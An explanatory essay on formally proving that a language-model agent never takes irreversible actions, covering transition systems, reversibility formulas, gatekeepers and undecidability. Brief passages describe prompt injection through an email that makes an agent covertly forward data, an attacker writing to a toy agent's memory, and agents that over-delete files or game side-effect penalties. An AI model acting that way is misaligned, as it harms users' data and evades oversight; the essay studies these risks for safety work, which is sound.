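# Can we prove that a language model will never take an irreversible action on a computer?

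## What a proof about a language model's actions would have to show

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a written specification. Engineers have used it for decades on chip designs and some critical software. Now that language models issue commands to real computers, researchers ask whether they could prove, before a model runs, that it will never take an action that nobody can undo. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) gives deleting a database and wiring a payment as examples.

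### The model and the loop around it

A language model is a neural network that maps a sequence of tokens to a probability for each possible next token. Tokens are pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, from a fixed list. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, and these normally stay the same while the model is in use. The same sequence therefore yields the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences. A much simpler procedure, the decoding rule, uses the probabilities to choose the next token. It may take the most probable token or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The new token goes at the end of the sequence, and the network runs again.

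That process does not read or change any files. To let the model do so, a developer puts it in a loop with a program that runs the model's output as a command and adds the result to the model's input. A language model in such a loop is an agent. If a user asks an agent to tidy a folder, the model might output a command that lists the folder, receive forty file names, and then output a command that deletes six of them.

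*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, puts household robotics and customer service tasks at 5 to 30 actions, and software engineering or web browsing tasks at 50 to 500 or more. It describes the longer tasks as beyond the reach of existing verification methods. Each action can depend on everything earlier in the sequence, so a line in a file that the agent opened at the start may affect its three-hundredth command.

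### The computer as a transition system

A transition system is a set of states with rules for which state can follow which. An operating system is one, at least in principle. Its state consists of what is on the disk and in memory, which programs are running, and who may read or change what. Each command moves the machine to another state. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent's environment this way, as a set of discrete states, a finite set of actions, a function that gives the next state for each state and action, a starting state, and a fixed list of safety conditions.

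A very small case is useful here. Suppose a computer holds one report and a backup of it. It has four possible states: both copies exist, only the report exists, only the backup exists, or neither does. One command deletes the report, another deletes the backup, and a third recreates a missing copy from the surviving one. As long as one copy survives, some sequence of commands leads back to having both. From the state with neither copy, no command leads anywhere else. Deleting the last copy is thus an irreversible action, meaning that no permitted sequence of later actions restores what was valued in the earlier state. (A definition that works on a real machine takes more care.)

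A state is reachable if some permitted run of the system leads to it. In the example, the empty state is reachable because two deletions in a row lead to it. The report is then lost even though the machine has worked as designed. A proof about the operating system alone cannot rule out this outcome, because it depends on which commands the system receives.

### What a proof establishes and what a proof assistant checks

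We could test an agent on this computer by giving it a thousand tasks and counting how often the report survives. In *Guardians of the Agents* (*ACM Queue*), Meijer makes the familiar objection that tests can reveal a fault but cannot prove that there are none. He adds that a language model's output varies from run to run, so a test that passed yesterday may fail today.

A proof covers every run at once. The usual tool is an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Proving both facts establishes, by induction, that the property holds in every reachable state, however many there are.

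If the states are few enough, a program called a model checker can search the transition system and either confirm the property or return a counterexample, a run that ends in a violation. Engineers often write the property in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Dantas and colleagues give the example G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access). G stands for "globally", and the formula means that at every moment, if the agent has not authenticated itself, it does not access the data. The property for the small computer would be G(report exists ∨ backup exists).

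Larger systems need a written proof. Programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, check every step of a formal proof. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one takes little computation. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro build much of their case on this difference. Their paper *Provably safe systems* (2023) mentions a checker for the Metamath proof language that takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. If a proof passes, nobody needs to trust its author, even if the author is an AI system.

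A proof still depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for its conclusion to hold for the real computer. This includes the description of the computer as well as the proof checker. Suppose the small computer also runs a nightly clean-up job that deletes old backups, and the description omits it. The report can then still disappear even though the proof is valid.

The description does not have to be exact, however. It can be an over-approximation, which is a simplified model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. If no unacceptable state is reachable in the simplified model, none is reachable in the real system. Nora Ammann defends this approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, and gives the example of a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50. That bound can be true without being precise, and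 it may be all a safety proof needs. Verification researchers call a method sound if it proves only properties that are true of the model under study. But an over-approximation that allows too much may include disasters that could never happen, and then the proof fails even though the real system is safe.

### The theorem

To make a claim about the agent, one has to treat the language model and the machine as a single system. Its state is a pair (c, s). Here c is the context, the whole sequence of tokens that the model has received and produced so far, and s is the state of the machine. At the start, c contains the developer's instructions and the user's request. One step then goes as follows:

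1. The weights and the decoding rule turn the context into an action, a = π(c).
2. The machine carries out the action and moves to s′ = d(s, a). It also produces some output o, such as a list of files or an error message.
3. The loop appends the action and its output to the context, so that c′ is c followed by a and o. If the user types something further, that goes on the end too.

The pair is now (c′, s′), and the next step begins. The theorem to be proved is this:

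*For every permitted user input, and every permitted starting state of the machine, no reachable pair (c, s) is unacceptable.*

The theorem is about states, but it can cover irreversible actions if the state includes a marker that switches on when such an action runs and never switches off. Baheri and Wei do essentially this. Their unsafe states are those in which a harmful or irreversible call has already occurred, and no action leads from an unsafe state back to a safe one.

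The small computer illustrates why the theorem is harder to prove than those in ordinary program verification. The machine executes a command to delete the last copy, so "at least one copy exists" is not an invariant of the machine. The invariant has to include the context. Whenever only one copy is left, the context must be one on which the model does not output the command that deletes it. Proving this requires reasoning about what the network computes on every context that could accompany a one-copy state, including contexts that no tester thought of.

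Other authors describe much the same system in different notation. *ProbGuard* (2025), a proposal for monitoring agents while they run, uses a single probabilistic transition system whose variables cover both the agent and its environment. Wu and colleagues write the goal as an empty intersection between the states reachable under the model's policy and the states that violate the safety conditions. They also claim that under attack this intersection is certain to be non-empty, because the behaviour of a continuous model is undecidable. This doesn't follow, because a question is undecidable when no single procedure answers every instance of it, which leaves open whether the intersection is empty for any particular model.

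The operating-system version of the claim is hard to credit to any one author. A short exchange on the forum LessWrong, *For GPT-style LLMs, is it possible to prove statements like the following?*, comes close, though it does not discuss a model operating a computer. It asks whether one can prove universal statements about a model, for example that no prefix of tokens has a certain effect on its output. The reply is that such statements are "theoretically possible to prove, but not remotely practical", with little argument for either part of that answer.

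### What somebody has to supply

The theorem has no definite meaning until someone specifies the model's weights, the decoding rule, the environment model, the safety specification and the permitted inputs.

The weights are in one respect the easy part, because they are a finite list of numbers, and anyone with the file has the exact weights rather than a simplified description of them. But a proof about them applies only to that file. Further training changes the function, so the developer then needs a new proof.

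Whether the theorem can be true depends partly on the decoding rule, which chooses each token. In exact arithmetic, the last stage of a standard language model gives every token a probability above zero. If the rule draws tokens in proportion to those probabilities, the model can produce any text, including a command that erases the disk. If the machine would obey that command, the theorem is false, however well the model is trained. An absolute guarantee therefore needs a rule that excludes improbable tokens, for instance by always choosing the most probable one. Otherwise, one can only prove a bound on the probability of reaching an unacceptable state.

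The environment model is a formal description of how the computer's state changes with each command. It supplies the function d and the outputs that go back into the context. Often it can't specify a single next state for each action, because a remote server's response depends on things the description leaves out. It can then give a set of possible next states and outputs, and the proof must hold for every member of the set.

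The safety specification is a formula that says which states or actions are unacceptable. People usually start with a requirement in ordinary language, and translating it into a formula is error-prone. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues report in their survey, language models translated English descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. More than 96 per cent of the results were grammatical, but only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent had the right meaning. Dantas and colleagues warn that these figures are not comparable with accuracy in other formal languages. A proof assistant would not catch a mistranslation of this kind, because it checks only that the proof establishes the formula it is given.

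The theorem also has to specify which inputs are permitted. A developer might limit their length, or allow only requests from a menu. If users may type anything, the theorem has to hold even when a user asks the agent to destroy the last copy of the report. Text from other people also enters the context through the machine's output. Meijer describes an agent that fetches and summarises a user's email. One message contains instructions to send the summary to an outside address and not to mention it, and the agent complies. This is called prompt injection. To cover it, the environment model has to allow for emails with any content, because anyone who emails the user could include instructions for the agent.

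### Proving the model and proving each action

The approach so far has been to prove something about the weights once, before deployment, and then run the agent without further checks. Another approach puts a program, called a gatekeeper, between the model and the computer. The gatekeeper lets an action through only if it passes a formal check, so this approach requires no proof about the weights.

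Suppose the machine starts in I, the set of acceptable machine states. In state s, the gatekeeper runs an action a only if it has a proof that d(s, a) is also in I; otherwise it does nothing or stops the agent. If stopping is itself safe, then by induction every reachable machine state is in I. This argument doesn't depend on the function π. On the small computer, the gatekeeper would refuse to delete the last copy of the report, whether the command came from a confused model or from an attacker's email.

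Baheri and Wei prove a result about a table of permitted actions because they think proving one about the model itself is hopeless in practice. They treat the model as an opaque controller that its owner replaces every few months and whose combined behaviour with its environment nobody can analyse directly. They show, at a chosen level of confidence, that any controller that keeps to the table has at most a chosen probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. They write that the certificate "belongs to the *interface*, not the model", so one language model can replace another without a new calculation. The result depends on assumptions about the environment, including that a short list of facts about the current state determines the probabilities of what happens next.

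A guarantee of this kind can be empty, because a table that permits only halting satisfies it. Baheri and Wei call that table "safe and useless". A proof about the weights would be more valuable in this respect, if anyone could obtain one, because it would show that the model avoids irreversible actions by itself, without a gatekeeper interrupting its work.

Checking each action still requires an environment model and a safety specification, but not the weights, the decoding rule or the permitted inputs. Meijer, who would require a proof for each plan before any of it runs, shows how easily the specification can be wrong. In his example, a user asks an agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt, and the model proposes deleting every file whose name ends in .txt because that plan is shorter. If the specification requires only that the two files be gone afterwards, the proof succeeds and the user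 loses all the other text files. Meijer's remedy is to add a frame condition, a clause requiring everything outside the request to stay as it was, which makes the plan fail the check. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969 as the frame problem.

### Guaranteed safe AI, its critics and its defenders

The fullest general statement of the programme is a position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). As an example of the weakness of testing, it notes that OpenAI spent several months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model (the paper's term for the environment model) describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes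 which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes how far the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

In the formal version, a policy π takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability for each next action. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system observes. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, m), and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range. The theorem about the agent is a special case. The number is the probability of ever reaching an unacceptable pair of state and action, and the verifier proves that it is zero. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. They place such a proof at level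 9, or at level 10 if people can read and check it.

Their scheme allows the verifier to examine either the AI system or its individual outputs, so it covers both uses of proof. They also give a reason to keep the world model separate from the policy. A usable description of an environment may be much simpler than a description of the system that acts in it, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. They leave open whether this holds in any given domain. It seems to hold for an operating system, at least until the description has to include the network.

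All such guarantees depend on the accuracy of the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to calculate how much its errors can weaken them. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 500 actions, that minimum is about 61 per cent.

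A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro had argued more boldly in a manifesto that mathematical proof is the only path to artificial general intelligence that people can be sure of controlling, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They want hardware that runs only software with a proof of compliance. They do not expect anyone to prove much about language models directly, because they consider the models' inner workings "far too messy to lend themselves to easy formal verification". They expect neural networks to help write verified programs that will generally replace them in powerful systems. Tegmark later called this division of labour "vericoding" in the talk *Provably Safe AI*: a person writes the formal specification, an AI system writes the code and the proof, and a small checker confirms the proof.

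Critics mostly accept the logic of such proofs but doubt the premises. Andrew Dickson, in an essay that Ammann quotes at length, argues that any proof will be about a severely simplified representation of the world, and so will guarantee little about the world itself. Zac Hatfield-Dodds titled his critical talk "Formal Verification is Overrated". Omohundro argues that AI will make proofs easy enough to find that society can demand them for critical infrastructure. Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 position paper, argues more modestly that the approach deserves serious investment, though it is not certain to succeed. She adds that any other route to safe AI also rests on assumptions about the world, which its advocates may never have written down.

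## How to define an irreversible action formally

To prove that an agent never takes an irreversible action, we must first specify what has to be restorable and which later actions may restore it. The simplest answer comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal, where researchers compare whole states. Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021), in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, call an action reversible in a state s if some sequence of further actions leads back to exactly s. In their example, driving a truck from A to B on one-way roads is reversible if some route leads from B to A, perhaps through C. Whether an action is reversible can depend on the state. On the small computer, deleting the report is reversible only while the backup exists.

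### Why exact restoration is too strict

Almost every action on a real computer fails this test. Even reading a file would count as irreversible, because by the time anyone undoes it, the clock has advanced and the log has new lines. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can revise work in progress, leaves elapsed time and tokens used out of the agent's state because nobody can recover them.

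Other residues are harder to dismiss. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested undo procedures on ordinary software tools. In an SQLite database, creating a table and then dropping it left an empty internal table behind if the new table used automatic numbering. In Git, the version-control program, a soft reset after a commit restored the files, the staging area and the branch, but in the middle of a merge it lost the markers that record that a merge is pending. The leftover table is probably harmless, but the lost markers could confuse the person doing the merge. Even to run these tests, Waghmare and Sufi had to decide what counted as the state. For SQLite they ignored the layout of the database file on disk, and for Git they ignored timestamps and the record of past branch positions.

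The definition needs a function v that picks out the part of the state that matters. For instance, v(s) might be the contents of every file in the user's home directory. An action taken in state s is reversible if some permitted sequence of later actions leads to a state t with v(t) = v(s).

### The formula

The corresponding property of a whole system is that, for every value x:

AG( v = x → AG EF (v = x) )

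This formula is written in computation tree logic (CTL), which treats the future as a tree of branching paths. A means "on every path from here", E means "on at least one path from here", G means "at every state along the path", and F means "at some state along the path". The formula means that if v has the value x at any reachable state, then from every later state some path leads to v = x again. Farzan (2020), in *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)*, uses the AG EF part, in other symbols, to express that a return to the initial state is always possible. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) calls AG EF reset the resettability property.

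The formula G(report exists ∨ backup exists) belongs to a simpler, linear-time logic, whose formulas describe single runs. A system satisfies such a formula if every run does. The closest linear-time candidate here is GF(v = x), but Randour explains in *Computation tree logic* that it requires every run to keep returning to v = x, not just to be able to. An agent that deletes the report and never uses the backup violates this formula, even though anyone could restore the report.

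No other linear-time formula works either. Suppose a file on a machine is either present or deleted, and a restore command is always available but need not be used. AG EF present is true of this machine. If the restore command is removed, every run of the new machine is still a run of the old one, so any linear-time formula that was true of the old machine is true of the new one, but AG EF present becomes false.

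An over-approximate environment model, which allows too much, can be used to prove that the system never reaches some state, but not that a return is possible, because the return route may use a step that the real machine lacks. Chrpa and colleagues study simplified models that drop some variables. If the simplified model has no route back, neither does the full one, so the action is irreversible. A route back in the simplified model proves that the action is reversible only if the actions along that route don't involve the dropped variables.

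We can still prove possibility for a particular system. *Proving Possibility Properties* (Lamport, 1998) does this by giving a way to reach the desired state from every reachable state. In its example, two counters, x and y, start at 0. Each step changes x by one or, when x is 0, changes y by one. It is always possible for y to reach 17, because some sequence of steps brings x to 0 and then y to 17. For files, the equivalent is a recovery procedure with a proof that it works from every reachable state.

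When the system includes a language model, the formula's A must range over what the agent does, and the inner E over what a permitted restorer could do. Otherwise, if the model always picks the most probable token and the machine is deterministic, the loop has only one future for each input. "Some path returns" would then mean that the agent itself will return, rather than that a restorer could.

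### A file, a backup and a delete command

On the small computer, let v indicate whether the report exists. We find the states from which someone can get the report back by starting with the two in which it exists, then repeatedly adding any state from which one command leads into the set. This adds the state with only the backup, because the copy command recreates the report. No command leads out of the state with neither copy, so the search ends with three states and leaves that one out.

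That last state is the only lost state, so the property reduces to "the system never reaches it", which is the earlier invariant that at least one copy exists. The search settled the question about possible futures using the machine alone, so we only have to prove an ordinary never-reached property about the agent.

Engineers usually write down the lost states by hand instead of searching for them, for example "no copy of this file exists". A proof is still sound if their set includes every true lost state, though any extra states rule out some harmless behaviour. If the set leaves out true lost states, the proof doesn't cover those losses.

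Suppose a report is at version 2 and its backup still holds version 1. If v records only whether a copy of the file exists, deleting the report doesn't change v, even though version 2 is lost. If v records the report's contents instead, restoring the backup is itself an irreversible action, because it overwrites version 2. The formula then holds only if the machine keeps every version of the report and nobody can delete any of them. A less demanding specification could cover only chosen values of x, such as versions that the user saved deliberately.

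### Who restores, how soon, and against what interference

Suppose the report's backup is on a server that only an administrator can read. Deleting the report is then irreversible if only the agent's own commands count as restoring actions, but reversible if the administrator's commands count too.

Waghmare and Sufi define exact restoration from the point of view of whoever takes the action. It requires a full record of the earlier state, existing authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider having seen the change. The last condition covers effects that leave the machine. On their five-level scale, an action whose recovery needs a human sits one level below irreversible. The scale is hard to apply consistently. When Sufi rated 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 ratings matched the project's own draft list. Assumptions about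 who can perform the recovery caused some of the mismatches. These ratings come from one co-author, so they are weak evidence of how much independent raters would agree.

In their browser tests, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tried, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor did not come back in any of the three. An environment model with a single rule for "close tab" would be wrong for some of these cases.

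The formula has no deadline either. A recovery that takes a year satisfies it, while a recycle bin that empties after thirty days does not. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, give each action a cost, which could be time, and ask whether the agent can get back to the earlier state within a budget k. In their example, a shopping agent can undo adding an item to a cart at a cost of 1. If it places an order and the item ships, getting back to the full cart costs at least 12: 10 to return the item, 1 to search again and 1 to add the item again. The worst-case cost has no bound, because the item may become unavailable each time the agent tries to add it.

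Other processes can also prevent recovery. Suppose a nightly job deletes old backups. After the agent deletes the report, EF(report exists) is still true, because on one path someone copies the backup before the job runs. A stricter definition requires the restorer to have a strategy that succeeds whatever the other processes do. This makes the question a two-player game, and a state is lost if the restorer cannot force a return from it. If the job may run before the restorer acts, the state with only the backup is lost.

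*Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction for actions with several possible outcomes. Weak reversal may succeed, while strong reversal succeeds whichever outcomes occur. Strong reversal may involve repeated attempts. Canonaco and colleagues explain that the guarantee then depends on a fairness assumption, which is that an action repeated forever will produce each of its possible outcomes infinitely often. That may be reasonable for an unreliable network connection, but an attacker could block the needed outcome every time.

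### How hard reversibility is to decide

*A Survey on Temporal Logics* (2010) reports that, once all the states are listed, checking a CTL formula takes time linear in the size of the model and of the formula. But planners describe a machine by its variables, and 300 yes-or-no variables give 2³⁰⁰ states, which is too many to list. Complexity results therefore measure difficulty relative to the length of the description.

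Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, showed that deciding whether an action is reversible is at least as hard as planning. They take any planning problem and add a blank state, an action "begin" from the blank state to the problem's starting state, and an action "end" from any goal state to the blank state. The only way to undo "begin" is to reach a goal state and take "end", so "begin" is reversible exactly when the problem has a solution. Planning is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the length of the problem's description. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for such problems. Deciding reversibility is still hard when only short undo sequences are allowed, and Morak and colleagues found this version harder than finding a short plan.

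Med and colleagues extended the analysis to actions with uncertain outcomes. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, extended it to command templates such as "delete file f", where f can be any file.

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does a predictable action have a route back? | PSPACE-complete |
| With uncertain outcomes, can a return succeed? | PSPACE-complete |
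| With uncertain outcomes, can the restorer guarantee a return? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Is every instance of a template reversible, for a fixed set of objects? | EXPSPACE-complete |
| The same, for any finite set of objects and any first-order condition on the starting state? | Undecidable |

Allowing for interference makes the problem certainly intractable rather than probably intractable, because EXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. The undecidability in the last row comes entirely from allowing arbitrary first-order conditions. None of these results involves a neural network, which adds further difficulties.

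They are also worst cases, and a designer can avoid them. Chrpa and colleagues study when one fixed sequence of actions can undo an action no matter which state it was taken in. If the action changes only variables named in its precondition, such a sequence exists exactly when one exists that uses only those named variables. An ordinary delete command fails this test because its precondition includes the report but not the backup needed to recover it. If the command can run only when an identical backup exists, a single copy command always undoes it, and the designer can check this without searching the rest of the machine.

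### Measuring lost options

A yes-or-no definition treats the loss of a temporary file and the loss of a company's archive alike. *POLAR* (2026), a system that scores agents' tool calls by how reversible they are, builds on earlier work in which agents learned such scores. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead measure how many options an agent has destroyed:

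d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

Here s is the current state, s′ is a baseline for comparison, S is the set of all states, and the sum runs over every x in S. R(s; x) measures how easily x can be reached from s. On a predictable machine, the simplest version of R is 1 if x is reachable from s and 0 if not. A discounted version gets smaller with each step needed to reach x. Training subtracts a multiple of d from the agent's reward.

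On the small computer, all four states are reachable from the state with both copies, and only one is reachable from the empty state. Destroying both copies therefore scores 3/4, and deleting just the report scores 0. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the scores become about 0.70 and 0.05, so even a harmless, recoverable change gets a small penalty.

A cruder measure depends only on whether the baseline is still reachable, so it gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, the agent had to push a box out of its way, and every push was irreversible in some respect. With the cruder penalty, the agent pushed the box into a corner, where nothing could move it again. With relative reachability, it took a slightly longer route and left the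 box movable.

The choice of baseline caused other failures. When Krakovna and colleagues compared outcomes with the starting state, the agent took a dish off a sushi conveyor to stop a customer from eating it. They then compared outcomes with the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. Under the discounted penalty, an agent rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor collected the reward and then put the vase back, so it broke. Comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step prevented both failures. But they point out that this baseline fails where inaction is disastrous. On a winding road, doing nothing always means a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

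The average over all states is a more serious problem for an operating system. Krakovna and colleagues say that computing it exactly is intractable beyond gridworlds. The average also gives every state equal weight. If a harmless command adds a log line that nobody can erase, every state without that line can no longer be reached, so the command may score as badly as a serious deletion. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value them, but then somebody again has to specify what matters.

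The penalty is also unsuited to an absolute guarantee, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. Krakovna and colleagues allow this because they want an agent to break eggs if its task is to make an omelette. A proof that the agent never causes an irreversible loss would need an explicit exception for losses that the user wants.

### Definitions that permit real loss

A definition can also be too loose. If v leaves out a folder, a proof about v doesn't rule out the agent erasing that folder. Less obviously, a definition is too loose if it accepts a substitute for restoration. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, has a category of "compensatable" actions, such as sending a mistaken notification and following it with a cancellation. The paper separates these from reversible actions. A specification that merged the two categories would count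 the mistake as undone even if people had already read the first message.

An undo can also destroy later changes. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file, a second writer added a change, and the undo then restored a snapshot taken before the agent's edit. Every time, this recovered the original bytes but erased the second writer's change. A merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved the later work when the two changes were in separate paragraphs, but left the file as it was when they were on the same line. Similarly, dropping a table that the agent had created returned an SQLite database to its earlier state but erased a row that someone had since added.

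The agent's edit was reversible under the single-action definition because the original file could be restored. The full formula is stricter because it also requires that v can always return to the value it has after the second writer's change. Restoring the snapshot therefore violates the formula unless another copy of that change survives. If the specification protects only the original version, the proof can succeed even though the second writer loses the work.

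## Why such a proof can exist in theory

An agent on a computer has only finitely many states, so a program with unlimited time could search them all and determine whether the agent ever reaches an unacceptable one. This doesn't contradict the computability theorems that several papers use to argue that such proofs are impossible, because those theorems concern machines with unlimited memory, or all possible programs at once. Random sampling of tokens is a more immediate difficulty, because it can leave some chance that the model takes an irreversible action.

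### Deciding the theorem by search

A search through the pairs (c, s) of context and machine state can decide the theorem, for the following reasons:

1. The context holds a limited number of tokens from a fixed list, so there are finitely many contexts. When it fills up, the loop drops or summarises old tokens, and the rule for doing so is part of the system.
2. A disk and memory with M bits between them have 2ᴹ states. The weights add none if they stay fixed. If the agent can overwrite its own weights, they count as part of the disk.
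3. The search starts from every permitted starting pair and repeatedly adds each pair that one more step can reach. Where a user or the network could send different messages, it adds a pair for each message. Messages have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them.
4. Eventually the search finds nothing new to add. It has then found every reachable pair, and the theorem is true exactly when none of them is unacceptable.

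The environment model can over-approximate the network by allowing it to deliver any message the machine can receive, so the proof doesn't require a description of the whole internet. The environment model's state does need a marker for harm on a remote server.

If the search finds no unacceptable pair, its list of pairs is an invariant and therefore a proof. A checker only has to confirm that the list contains every starting pair, that every step from a pair on the list leads to another pair on the list, and that no pair on the list is unacceptable. So whenever the theorem is true of a finite system, a proof exists, though it may be extremely long.

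### A toy agent

Suppose a machine holds two files, A and B. For each file, one bit records whether the main copy exists and another whether the backup exists, so the machine has 16 possible states. The agent has four actions. "Copy A" uses the surviving copy of A to recreate the missing one, and "delete A" removes the main copy. The actions for B work the same way.

The model sees only its last three actions. Its memory may contain none, one, two or three of them, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 contexts. A policy is a table that gives one action for each context. There are at most 85 × 16 = 1,360 pairs.

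At the start, the memory is empty and each file has only its main copy. A careful policy copies A, deletes A, copies B, deletes B and then begins again, choosing each action by looking at the previous one. The search finds these pairs:

| Memory | Copies of A | Copies of B | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Main | Main | Copy A |
| Copy A | Main, backup | Main | Delete A |
| Copy A, delete A | Backup | Main | Copy B |
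| Copy A, delete A, copy B | Backup | Main, backup | Delete B |
| Delete A, copy B, delete B | Backup | Backup | Copy A |
| Copy B, delete B, copy A | Main, backup | Backup | Delete A |
| Delete B, copy A, delete A | Backup | Backup | Copy B |

The action in the last row leads back to the pair in the fourth row, so the search is complete after seven pairs. Each file has at least one copy in all seven pairs, so the agent can run forever without losing either file.

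Now we change one of the 85 entries, so that when the memory is "copy A, delete A", the policy deletes B instead of copying it. The search finds the loss at the fourth pair and returns the counterexample "copy A, delete A, delete B". No copy of file B is left at that point, so "copy B" cannot restore it.

The careful policy uses only seven of the entries in its table of actions, so the theorem would still be true whatever the other 78 contained. But it can fail if someone else can write to the memory. Suppose an attacker writes "copy A" to the memory when A has not been copied. The careful policy then deletes A, which destroys the only copy. The theorem is now false, even though the table hasn't changed, because the policy can receive inputs that were previously ruled out.

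### The number of states in a real agent

A model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and a context of one million tokens has about 200,000^1,000,000 possible inputs, or roughly 10 to the power 5.3 million. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) calculates that even a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of just 20 tokens. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is commonly estimated at about 10⁸⁰.

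The machine contributes far more states than the model does. A one-terabyte disk holds eight trillion bits, so it has about 10 to the power of 2.4 trillion possible states. Most differences between these states don't matter to any given safety specification, and a good proof would ignore them, while a plain search would still check each state separately.

Chess is a familiar example of a problem that is decidable but too large to compute. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) puts the number of positions at around 10⁴⁴. Working backwards from the final positions would determine the right move in every position, but no computer could finish the calculation. Finiteness shows that some procedure would find the answer, but not how long the best procedure would take.

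### The undecidability objection

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will halt on that input. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. "Never issues an irreversible command" looks like a property of this kind.

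*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the result to AI. Suppose a procedure Harm(R, D) could always determine whether running program R on input D harms humans. For any program T and input I, we could write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T halts on I. A procedure that could determine this would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm(R, D) cannot exist.

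Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from arbitrary programs to a superintelligent machine by assuming that the machine can simulate any Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) and that its input is as complex as the state of the world. They acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, but consider those restrictions incompatible with a machine that helps with epidemics, poverty or climate change.

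The usual reply is that nobody needs to verify arbitrary programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, draws an analogy with mathematics, where Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every statement. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which considers powerful AI systems impossible to contain, accepts the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues "only for arbitrary programs".

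This reply is correct but incomplete, because a particular program can be harmless even though we can't prove it. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and erases the disk if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program never erases anything. But proving this from the axioms would also prove that they are consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this strength can't prove their own consistency.

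CSER also argues that engineers can build an AI system that does not run arbitrary subroutines. Such a system would not run the contradiction-hunting program, but most agents with a command line can write and run any program that fits on the machine.

A better answer is that the computer is finite. If a computer with M bits keeps searching for a contradiction, it must eventually run out of memory or return to an earlier state. Whether it erases the disk before then can be determined in a finite number of steps. A developer can specify the machine's exact size, so the proof has to cover only the scripts that fit on it.

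Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, find this answer unhelpful in practice because they think checking a finite computer takes a much larger computer, which would need a still larger one to check it, and so on. But checking a deterministic machine from one starting state, with no further input, takes only about twice the machine's memory. The checker can simulate the machine, which takes about M bits, and count its steps up to 2ᴹ, which takes about M more. By that point the machine must have repeated a state. The running time, however, becomes impossibly long. The chain of ever larger checkers isn't necessary either, because the theorem is about the agent's computer. The checker belongs to the trusted base, and people can keep it small enough to inspect.

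Melo and colleagues also describe an adversarial program that contains the verifier's code. It runs the verifier on itself and then does the opposite of whatever the verifier predicts. With unlimited memory and time, this defeats any verifier. On a bounded machine, it works only if the program has enough memory and time to run the whole verification. A verifier on a separate computer can use more memory and time than the agent has, which would prevent the program from finishing the verification.

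They recommend building systems from parts with known properties, and they do not conclude that safety proofs are impossible. They also give a decidable case similar to the finiteness argument. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation, so it always finishes. If its input has L bits, somebody could check all 2ᴸ possible inputs. They call this decidable but intractable.

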